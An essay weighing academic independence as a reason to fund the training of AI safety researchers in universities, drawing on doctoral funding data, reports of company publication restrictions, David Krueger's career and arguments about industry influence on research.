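# Academic independence as a reason to train AI safety researchers in universities

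## What academic independence means and where AI safety researchers are trained

AI safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Much of it happens at the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Universities also do some of it and train people for it through doctorates. A doctorate is slow, so funders and students need a reason to prefer it to a job or a short fellowship. One common reason is independence, since university researchers do not work for the companies whose systems they study. Whether that justifies training safety researchers in universities depends on what independence consists of and how much of it a university provides.

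Academic independence, in the sense that matters for this question, is the freedom to do four things without the consent of the party studied:

- choose a research question;
- obtain the means to study it, which in AI usually means money, computing power and access to models;
- publish the answer;
- keep one's job afterwards.

The words about consent narrow the definition considerably. Every researcher depends on somebody, whether a grant agency, a head of department or a hiring committee, and any of them can distort research. But a professor who needs a government grant to study a company's model is still independent of the company unless it can stop the work or punish her for it.

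Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, use the related idea of academic authority, the legitimacy with which universities claim to judge knowledge "independently of political or commercial power". They trace it to shared practices such as peer review and openness about methods. Academic authority belongs to institutions, whereas the four-part definition applies to individual researchers, so a university may have great authority while a particular student in it has little freedom.

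Suppose a doctoral student wants to find out whether a company's chatbot gives dangerous advice late in long conversations. Her adviser likes the question, and nobody at the company can stop her from publishing. But she reaches the model through the company's paid service, and the company can close her account. She also has only black-box access, meaning she can send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its internal workings or training data. So she is free to choose her question and publish her results, but has little control over the means of doing the research. If the same company also pays her stipend, her livelihood depends on it too.

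A safety researcher employed by the company is in nearly the opposite position, with ample resources and a good salary but no right to publish without approval. A former OpenAI employee anonymously described that approval process in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. He recalled that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how control over publication can influence which questions researchers choose to study.

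### How a doctorate works

A doctoral student works for several years under an adviser, a professor who guides the research and often finds the money for it. In the United States, computer science doctoral graduates of 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal government's centre for science statistics. That figure excludes students who left without finishing. Most students pay little or no tuition (87% of these graduates had at least some of their fees waived), and they live on a stipend.

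A student's independence depends more on who pays the stipend than on its size. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which surveys North American computing departments every year, distinguishes three main kinds of support in *Graduate Support*. Teaching assistants help with courses, and in the United States universities pay 99% of them from their own funds. Research assistants work on a professor's project, and outside grants pay for about 60% of them. These grants may come from a government agency, a foundation or a company, and are normally for a specific topic. Fellowships support the student without requiring either kind of work. They pay best, at a median of $34,000 for nine months against roughly $27,000 for a research assistantship, but only about one supported student in fifteen has a full one. A student who holds a fellowship in her own name can change topic, or even adviser,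 without losing her income, so a funder who wants to buy independence in particular, and not just more research, has some reason to pay for fellowships.

Doctoral students who rely on public money can be wholly independent of AI companies and still lose their places because of a budget dispute in Washington. Miller and Smith, writing for the Association of American Universities, reported in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that major American research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. Agarwal, also writing for the association, blames uncertainty about federal funding. The decline covers all fields, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

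During these years the student has to publish, which in machine learning mostly means conference papers rather than journal articles. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest conferences in the field, runs its review roughly as follows. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. The organisers do not assign it to reviewers who, in the previous three years, have shared an employer or written a research article with an author. The reviewers, who are also anonymous, assess the paper, the authors reply, and both discuss it. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set a submission deadline of 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks later.

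Most papers submitted to large machine learning conferences are not accepted. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew about 5,000 of the ICLR papers before a decision, and the acceptance rate among papers that reached a decision was nearer 39%.

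Researchers can still share a paper that is rejected, because NeurIPS lets authors post papers online before and during review, and most of the field does so. But a rejected student loses credit, which jobs and grants depend on. The resulting pressure to produce papers that reviewers accept and colleagues cite is called publication incentives. It differs from a company's veto, though it may also steer students away from some questions. When NeurIPS accepts a paper, its authors must also declare who funded the work and any relevant financial ties from the previous 36 months. This declaration appears only in the final version, so reviewers normally judge a paper without knowing who funded it.

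A student who becomes a professor may eventually get tenure, a permanent post from which a university can dismiss her only for narrow reasons. The usual American terms come from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Under these terms, a new teacher serves a probation of at most seven years. After that, the university may end the appointment only for "adequate cause", apart from retirement and extraordinary financial emergencies. The AAUP also holds that teachers are entitled to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", so long as they do their other duties adequately. These principles bind a university only as far as it has adopted them. They also don't guarantee resources for research, so a tenured professor whose grants run out keeps her salary and office but may have no students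 or computing power.

Doctoral students have academic freedom in principle but nothing like tenure to protect it. *Academic Freedom* (2020), by a committee of the Organization of American Historians, extends that freedom to research assistants and graduate instructors. A student's income may depend on one adviser's grant, and her next job on that adviser's letter of recommendation. Of the 2024 computer science graduates that NCSES counted, 58% held temporary visas, and students on such visas usually have to stay enrolled to stay in the country. Doctoral students will also be looking for work within a few years, very possibly at a company, since industry is the top destination for new computing doctorates in the CRA data.

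This complicates the case for funding doctorates. The argument from independence tends to bring to mind a tenured professor, but the grant funds a student, who has the least protection in the department. Much of a student's independence probably comes from her adviser, who can take the blame for an unwelcome paper and find other money if a company withdraws. A funder should therefore care about who the adviser is, and who pays the adviser, at least as much as about which university it is.

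### Where safety research happens and how people get into it

Besides universities and AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes employ safety researchers. The nonprofits include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests AI models from outside the companies. The government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

None of the four settings fully provides all four freedoms. Company researchers can work with unreleased models, but their employer decides what they may publish. Nonprofit staff can usually choose their questions and move quickly, but they need a company's cooperation to test unreleased models. Many also rely on a few donors. The largest donor is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which according to Transformer has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits,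 universities and individual researchers working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges. Government institutes have public money and some official standing, but they answer to ministers whose priorities can change.

Researchers also move often between these places. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew, and is now head of safety at the US government's centre. So where a person works is an imperfect guide to how independent they are.

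The traditional route into these jobs is a doctorate, and companies, nonprofits and governments all recruit from doctoral programs. Other people join as engineers and learn safety research at work. A third route, which has grown quickly, is the short fellowship. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which a nonprofit runs mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend twelve weeks on a project with an experienced mentor. They receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, while the median research assistant in a computing department gets about $3,050 a month during the academic year. Fellows on technical tracks also get a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Fellows can apply to stay on for another six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

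MATS had 631 alumni by the second half of 2026, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. This figure is self-reported, and we can infer little from it about what the training adds. Transformer puts the admission rate close to Harvard's, and many people admitted to such a selective program would probably have entered the field anyway.

Independence depends partly on who does the teaching. MATS mentors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as staff of nonprofits such as Redwood Research. For an earlier cohort, MATS also listed people from METR and the UK AI Security Institute. A fellow may therefore learn from someone at a company whose models she later examines. She gets up-to-date expertise that a university department may lack, but she also starts her career with a tie to that company. A student can combine the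 two routes by spending a summer at MATS during a doctorate.

### How model building moved into companies

Modern AI came out of universities. Academic researchers built the first artificial neural networks and did much of the early work on training them, including backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network to reduce its errors. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto later helped show that large networks could recognise speech and images. As recently as the late 2010s, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors (GPUs), which a university group could afford.

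The origins of AI safety are less academic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and his essays drew many of today's researchers into the subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up similar concerns at Oxford in 2003. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which gave the subject a base in a leading computer science department. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics still regarded it as "very fringe" until quite recently. Universities therefore have no long tradition of safety research, although student interest is now strong.

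By then the most advanced models were becoming too hard for universities to build. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT model on it a year later. By 2025 a leading model required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also became less willing to share their research. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the heads of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence cite DeepMind's six-month embargoes on papers and its stricter internal review. They concede that universities lack the computing power, data and engineers to teach students to build large models. They run a university institute and are asking for more support for such institutes, but this admission does not make them look good.

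In the latest count, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judges which models are notable based on whether they advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or were highly cited. Epoch does not try to list every model, and its criteria probably favour large and famous releases.

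The count also measures who builds models, not who studies them. A safety researcher can study a model that someone else built if she has enough access to it, but developers often limit this access. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and the most common form of release was access through a company's own interface. When model building moved into companies, university researchers remained free to choose their questions and publish their answers, but they became far more dependent on companies for the means to do their research.

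Supporters of university training argue that researchers who do not work for AI companies will study what the companies neglect and criticise them openly, and that policymakers will believe them. Sceptics reply that company money and the demands of academic careers have already greatly weakened this independence. Others would look for independence in nonprofits and government institutes, or would give some of it up for the access that comes with working at a company, especially if they expect AI to do most of the research humans do now within a few years.

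## The case for universities: freedom to choose topics, to criticise and to be believed

Written out step by step, the argument for training AI safety researchers in universities runs like this:

1. Companies that build AI systems have reason not to look for some of the dangers in those systems, or not to publish what they find.
2. The public and its governments need to know about these dangers, and need to hear about them from people they can believe.
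3. Company researchers cannot meet this need by themselves, because an employer can decide what they study, what they publish and whether they keep their jobs.
4. University researchers can meet much of it. They can pick topics that companies neglect, test and criticise the companies openly, and speak without a commercial stake in the answer.
5. Universities have too few of these researchers, and they produce more of them mainly through doctorates.
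6. No other institution supplies the same independence as well or at the same scale.

Therefore funders who want AI to be safe should pay to train safety researchers in universities.

The argument requires that professors can do more than company researchers without a company's consent, and enough more to justify a slow training. It doesn't require company researchers to be dishonest or professors to be unusually brave. Few people in the field would deny that companies have awkward facts to hide. There is much more disagreement about whether professors are as free as the argument supposes, and whether a nonprofit would do the job better.

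### Topics, criticism and credibility

The advantage that supporters claim for universities has three parts, and each could be true without the others.

A company has good reason to study a safety problem that makes its products look bad this year. It has much less reason to support work that may take a decade, or that might lead to the conclusion that nobody should build the product. A professor can pursue such work for as long as she can pay for it. The essay *Saving Academics from Themselves*, in the magazine Asterisk, considers the slowness of universities a virtue because it makes them "a temporal counterweight to short-run trends". An academic career can last for decades, so a professor can outlast a research fashion. Her students can't count on doing so, because they need to publish within a year or two and their reviewers may follow the same fashion.

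Freedom to choose a topic also does little for researchers if their topic needs a company's computers. Zellers writes in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that he turned down all his academic offers partly because he felt he could best pursue the work he cared about at OpenAI.

A university can protect a professor's job and her right to publish criticism, but it can't give her the access she needs to find a dangerous flaw in a company's model.

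Credibility depends on the audience as well as the researcher. Policymakers may believe a professor who has an unpublicised consulting contract with an AI company, and ignore an independent researcher with no title. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, links credibility to independence. In Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023), she argued that independent researchers can challenge the powerful in ways that anyone with a commercial stake cannot. She also said that academic advice on regulation was essential because companies alone were deciding how to use AI, without having to bear the consequences.

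In Véliz's view, a university post is a good place to be independent, but a professor's independence also depends heavily on who provides the money. She worried that technology companies were paying for more and more research on AI ethics, and she valued her own institute's funding because it came from elsewhere, as part of a £150 million gift in 2019 from the financier Stephen Schwarzman.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Times Higher Education that academics should also be involved because universities can bring together social scientists, psychologists and lawyers to work out how AI will affect jobs, politics and the mind. Without academics, he said, policy would come from focus groups, government departments or the arbitrary decisions of companies. This argument depends on the range of disciplines in universities, so it would hold even if companies let their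 staff say whatever they liked.

### Krueger's choice of academia over industry

David Krueger, the Montreal professor who recalled how fringe safety research once seemed, made the fullest case for universities when explaining his own career in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021). He wrote it shortly after accepting a tenure-track job at Cambridge. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk that AI causes human extinction.

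Krueger granted that companies offer more resources and fewer duties besides research, and that people inside a company may influence how it builds and releases advanced AI. He called these good reasons, "but far from definitive". Some of his reasons for preferring a university were personal. He didn't much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and disliked the thought of having a boss.

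He thought a university made a better "bully pulpit" for advocacy than a company, using an American term for a position that gives its holder a public platform. He wrote that a tenure-track post at a leading university has higher status than a research job at a company, and that many academics regard technology company employees as somewhat suspect. Companies do not support many forms of outspoken advocacy, and they are unlikely to back regulation that threatens their core business. Tenure also gives much better job security than a company job.

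How much a public platform matters to researchers depends on what they want to say. Krueger believed that "radical governance solutions" were probably necessary, along with political activism in alliance with critics of the big technology companies. Someone who expects engineers to solve the problem inside companies has much less use for a platform. One commenter, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, was unsure that radical measures or activism would be necessary, but still found the bully pulpit Krueger's most persuasive argument.

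Krueger's other main argument was that academics train more new researchers. He estimated that an academic can produce about 10 in five years, against about 3 for someone in industry, but he called this a "quick estimate" and gave no data for it. He also expected the difference to compound as new researchers train others. If everyone kept training others at those rates, one professor would lead to 120 new researchers after ten years and one company scientist to 15.

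Real growth would be far slower. Most doctoral graduates do not become professors, and a student who starts a doctorate today will probably not be supervising anybody in five years. The estimate also leaves out what the students would have done otherwise. The newsletter writer made a related objection, that students can get mentoring from ordinary doctoral programmes and that a field may grow more through good research, which gives other people something to work on. So the ratio of 10 to 3 is best read as a claim that professors spend much more of their time teaching people to do research, which is very likely true.

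Krueger said the choice depended mainly on how soon powerful AI would arrive. He thought academia became "a clear win within 5-10 years", so a person would have to be quite confident that powerful AI was coming sooner to prefer industry. He agreed with a commenter that the window was more like 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a doctorate. He also agreed that a person at the company that eventually builds transformative AI would have more influence than an outsider, though it is hard to know in advance which company that will be.

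After about a year at Cambridge, he still thought academia was the best option for training people quickly and giving them credentials. In many conversations he had heard three main objections: that time was short, that academics lacked access to large models, and that universities rewarded less relevant work. He accepted all three as valid, but thought that companies seemed keen to give academic collaborators access, that safety work was becoming easier to publish, and that a student with the right adviser could have nearly total freedom. A Cambridge rule capped him at eight doctoral students at once, though he thought he could get around it. He also expected to spend about $1 million a year as a professor, but donors had so much money that he wondered whether he should find a way to spend ten times as much.

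### What company researchers may publish and say

Krueger offered little evidence in 2021 that companies restrict their researchers. Journalists and former employees have supplied a good deal since.

The anonymous former OpenAI employee who described the company's publication review also told Transformer that researchers faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, however, remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and free to do research with no product in view, though he suspected that this had become harder. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind began turning their research into products. If that is right, company researchers lost freedom as their work became commercially valuable, and they could lose more.

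Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules, according to a Financial Times report of April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI were subject to a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the same report, in which one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers for general use now".

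Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. When a company delays a paper on a better training method to protect its advantage, the public loses little safety information. It matters more when a company withholds evidence of a model's faults. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition therefore does not ensure that companies expose each other's faults. A professor does not have these commercial reasons to keep quiet about either company.

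In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied that it had narrowed the work and said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), which cites Wired. Both accounts could be true, since a team may gain new tasks while its least welcome findings become harder to publish.

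From at least 2019, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped it, said it had never taken back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes Google DeepMind contracts that kept some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended them as standard. These contracts make it harder to quit in protest, though they don't stop anyone from criticising the company.

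Company researchers may also lose their team or their job. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 OpenAI staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought people were individually giving up as the company concentrated on products. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who led the team studying how ready the world was for such systems, left that October, and that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its members to other groups.

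In the most serious case, which is disputed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. The three said that they had warned colleagues about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control, and that nobody gave them a written account of what they had mishandled. OpenAI answered that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the breach went beyond what their open letter described, and that the dismissals were "not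 about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. But even if OpenAI's account is right, company researchers are limited in what they can say. Their employer may reasonably forbid them to discuss secret designs with outsiders, and those designs contain some of the facts most relevant to safety. Professors could not lose their jobs for revealing such designs, mainly because they would never have seen them.

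All this evidence is biased towards critics, because contented employees rarely give interviews about their employer's publication rules. Several of the critics are also anonymous. Companies publish a good deal of safety research, and OpenAI says that its staff debate safety internally every day, often in highly critical terms, so I would not conclude that company researchers are silent. But they do seem to need permission for the kind of public criticism that a professor can publish without it. The reports from two different companies are similar enough that a few personal grievances are unlikely to explain them.

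People inside companies still get warnings out. In 2026 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The companies said they were prepared to slow down releases. Casar's response counts against the claim that professors are more credible, because he wanted to hear from insiders, who had seen the models. But anonymous employees can't easily testify, answer a rebuttal or publish their methods. Professors can also criticise a company year after year, whereas whistleblowing is not generally repeatable, according to *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

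### Where Krueger's advocacy ended up

Krueger's later academic career allowed him to work on a topic that many colleagues still considered odd, and to publish it in the mainstream. He was at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. *David Krueger*, a biography from CIFAR, the Canadian organisation that appointed him to a research chair in 2025, lists papers from those years on subjects close to his original worries. One, at a major machine learning conference in 2022, examined goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

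He also used his position to speak publicly about AI risk. In 2023 he initiated the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration by researchers and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same year he served as a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. He moved to the University of Montreal in 2024, and in November 2025 he announced that his new nonprofit, Evitable, was hiring.

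Evitable campaigns against the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues for an indefinite pause, which governments might enforce by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Its plans for 2026 included opinion polling, focus groups and an effort to turn the American midterm elections into a "referendum" on further development of the most advanced AI. It's hard to imagine an AI company continuing to employ a researcher who ran this campaign.

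Company leaders have become more willing to talk about slowing down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to do so in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Krueger told the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency (2026) that slowing was not enough and demanded an immediate international moratorium. In 2021 he had predicted that companies would not support policies that threatened their core business. The executives' support for a slowdown is compatible with that prediction, since it stops short of a halt, which would end much of their business.

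Still, Krueger is on leave from Montreal for 2026 while he runs this campaign, and he is not taking new students. A university gives a professor a title and much control over his time, but it doesn't normally supply publicists, pollsters and organisers. Evitable still relies on the title. It names its founder's credentials as one of three things that set it apart from similar groups, and one donor said he gave partly because Krueger had trained under Yoshua Bengio and written papers with Geoffrey Hinton. Anadolu introduced him as a safety researcher at the University of Montreal.

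Bengio, also a Montreal professor, has done something similar with research as co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is "designed to be trustworthy and safe", according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Some people who left OpenAI seeking more freedom also chose nonprofits. Cunningham went to METR, as Gizmodo reported, and Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy. A few prominent people can't establish a general pattern, but in these cases the university was more a source of standing than the place where the independent work happened. That weakens the claim that only universities can support such work.

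Tenure seems to have mattered less than Krueger expected. CIFAR still describes him as an assistant professor, a rank people usually hold before getting tenure. He was probably protected because no AI company employed him and other people were willing to pay for his work.

### Employing critics and training them

Nearly everything so far supports the claim that universities should employ critics of AI companies. That they should also train safety researchers is a separate claim that needs more support. A funder could accept all of Véliz's argument and still conclude that the money should go to new professorships or to computing for existing professors.

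A grant for doctoral students pays for independent research while they train, much of it on projects that a professor could not carry out alone. It also trains people whom universities will need if they are to employ critics in future, although most graduates leave academia. Purdue University's *Eleven Tips for Choosing Academia as a Career* (2018) cites a Computing Research Association estimate that 57% of new doctoral graduates in computing took jobs in industry and fewer than 20% took tenure-track posts in the United States. At that rate, a funder would pay for more than five doctorates, or roughly 28 years of study, to get one new tenure-track professor in the United States. Students who choose safety research may behave differently, and some will find academic jobs in other countries.

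A supporter can reply that university training gives people habits of independence that they keep wherever they go. Alex Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on AI alignment at Oregon State University, held a research post at Berkeley and then joined Google DeepMind. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner resigned over a contract with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This one case cannot show whether his doctorate influenced the decision. Kokotajlo and Cunningham also gave up jobs on principle, and people leave companies for reasons unrelated to where they studied.

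Timelines also affect the two claims differently. Krueger (2026) wrote in January that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changed course. If he is right, a student who starts a doctorate now will finish around the time her training stops mattering, whereas a professor can speak out immediately. Krueger's decision to spend 2026 campaigning and take no new students fits that forecast better than it fits his estimate of ten new researchers every five years.

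## The case that company money and academic careers weaken that independence

Several academics who study industry influence doubt that universities still offer the independence that some funders of doctorates are paying for. They mainly argue that a company can tilt a whole field in its favour by choosing whom and what to support, even if every researcher in the field is honest and the company censors no papers.

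Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) made this argument about AI ethics in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) made it about technology research generally in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, with most of their examples from social media. O'Connor and Callender (2026) applied it to their own discipline, philosophy, in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up*. They had written an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose conflicts of interest, meaning financial or personal ties that could bias a researcher's judgement. About 170 people had signed it by early July 2026. None of these works is mainly about AI safety research, but the mechanisms they describe would apply to any field that depends on the companies it studies.

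### The tobacco comparison

In 1954 American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. They preferred basic research on cancer or on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were still useful to the industry. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and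 medical schools that had received them.

The Abdallas conclude from this history that funding can serve four purposes for a company. It can improve the company's image, give it influence over universities, affect what individual scientists study, and help it find sympathetic academics to use in court or before legislators. They find that technology companies have done things that could serve each purpose. For example, they report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it.

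The Abdallas think technology companies' money distorts research whether or not the companies intend it to. They do not claim that the companies set out to corrupt research. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced out their internal documents, and nobody has comparable documents for AI. When colleagues told the Abdallas that peer review would catch any bias, they replied that medicine had peer review too. Google used similar reasoning about funding when it questioned a watchdog's reports on its academic funding because its rival Oracle funded the watchdog.

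*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the comparison to regulation. An industry facing new rules gains from delay, so it has reason to stress scientific controversy and the need for more research. Regulators sometimes do need more evidence, so not every call for it is suspect.

The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which the Abdallas admit. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to trace a social harm to an algorithm than a death to smoking. The Abdallas also say they chose tobacco partly because readers react badly to it and so think more critically about technology money. That may make the comparison persuasive, but it isn't evidence that the two industries behave alike.

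A bigger difference is that AI companies publicise some of the dangers of their own products. Tobacco companies reassured smokers, whereas leaders of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The philosopher Victor Kumar notes in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) that AI companies even fund research on existential risk, and suggests that this may help them by making the technology look enormously powerful. That may be so, but if denying a danger and publicising it both count as self-interest, the tobacco comparison is little help in predicting what companies will say.

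A narrower version of the comparison is still plausible. A company could sincerely warn about dangers that the whole industry may create in future, and still prefer that nobody look closely at the faults of the product it sells now. If so, companies would tend to support research on those future dangers and neglect research on the faults of their current products.

### How funders influence a field

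Companies can influence research topics most directly by paying for some and not others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call one form of this "industrial distraction", in which a company funds sound research into other causes of a harm that its product also causes. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on exercise and obesity. Social media companies supported studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories, which directs attention to users and away from platform design. An AI company could do the same by paying for useful work on how criminals misuse chatbots but none on whether its training methods give models unintended goals.

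A company can influence professors' research without rejecting anyone. The Abdallas describe technology companies as a "pseudo-granting body", because professors who need money will shape their proposals to suit whoever offers it. A company may also review papers that professors write with its staff. Leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers.

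Companies that control data and models can influence even researchers who take no money from them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Social Science One, a programme through which Facebook promised data to academics. Researchers waited almost two years for the data, and several papers had come out before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check the data against. In a later collaboration on the 2020 American election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

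AI researchers are somewhat better placed than researchers who need a company to prepare a dataset for them. Anyone with black-box access to a released model can design and run her own tests. But a researcher who hopes for deeper access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it.

Companies are also prominent at the conferences where researchers present their work. The Abdallas found that NeurIPS had had at least two large technology companies as top-level sponsors every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company. The exception, a workshop on AI in finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Workshop organisers choose speakers and topics, so they can influence which questions a field treats as normal. However, sponsors do not decide which papers NeurIPS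 accepts, and it would be hard to organise a workshop on AI without anyone who had worked in the industry.

Reviewers and editors have more direct power over other people's careers. They are usually senior researchers, and company support can help a researcher become senior. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that undisclosed company ties are common among the field's editors and reviewers as well as its authors. Even a researcher who has never taken company money may therefore need the approval of company-funded editors and reviewers.

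### Selection without corruption

Choosing whom to fund may be the hardest influence to detect, because it leaves each researcher's work unchanged. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper on whether a type of AI system causes some harm. Fifty use a demanding method that finds harm in 80% of studies, and fifty use a quicker one that finds it in 20%. Together they report harm in 40 + 10 = 50 of the 100 papers.

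Now a company gives the second group enough money to double its output. The first group still publishes 50 papers, of which 40 report harm. The second now publishes 100, of which 20 report harm. The share of papers reporting harm falls from 50% to 40% (60 of 150), though nobody has altered a result. This is a selection effect of funding, a bias that arises because funders support researchers whose topics or methods already suit them.

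The effect grows if new researchers learn their methods from whoever publishes most. The second group now writes two thirds of the papers. Suppose it also trains two thirds of the next generation. If the company keeps doubling the output of everyone who uses the quicker method, the share of papers reporting harm falls to 32%. A reader who sorted the papers by method would still find harm reported in 80% of those using one method and 20% of those using the other. But the selection misleads people who count papers or ask what most experts think, as a busy policymaker might.

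Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that something like this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the 1970s cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to measure deaths, which was slow and expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, and arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how regulators should judge the drugs. After Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

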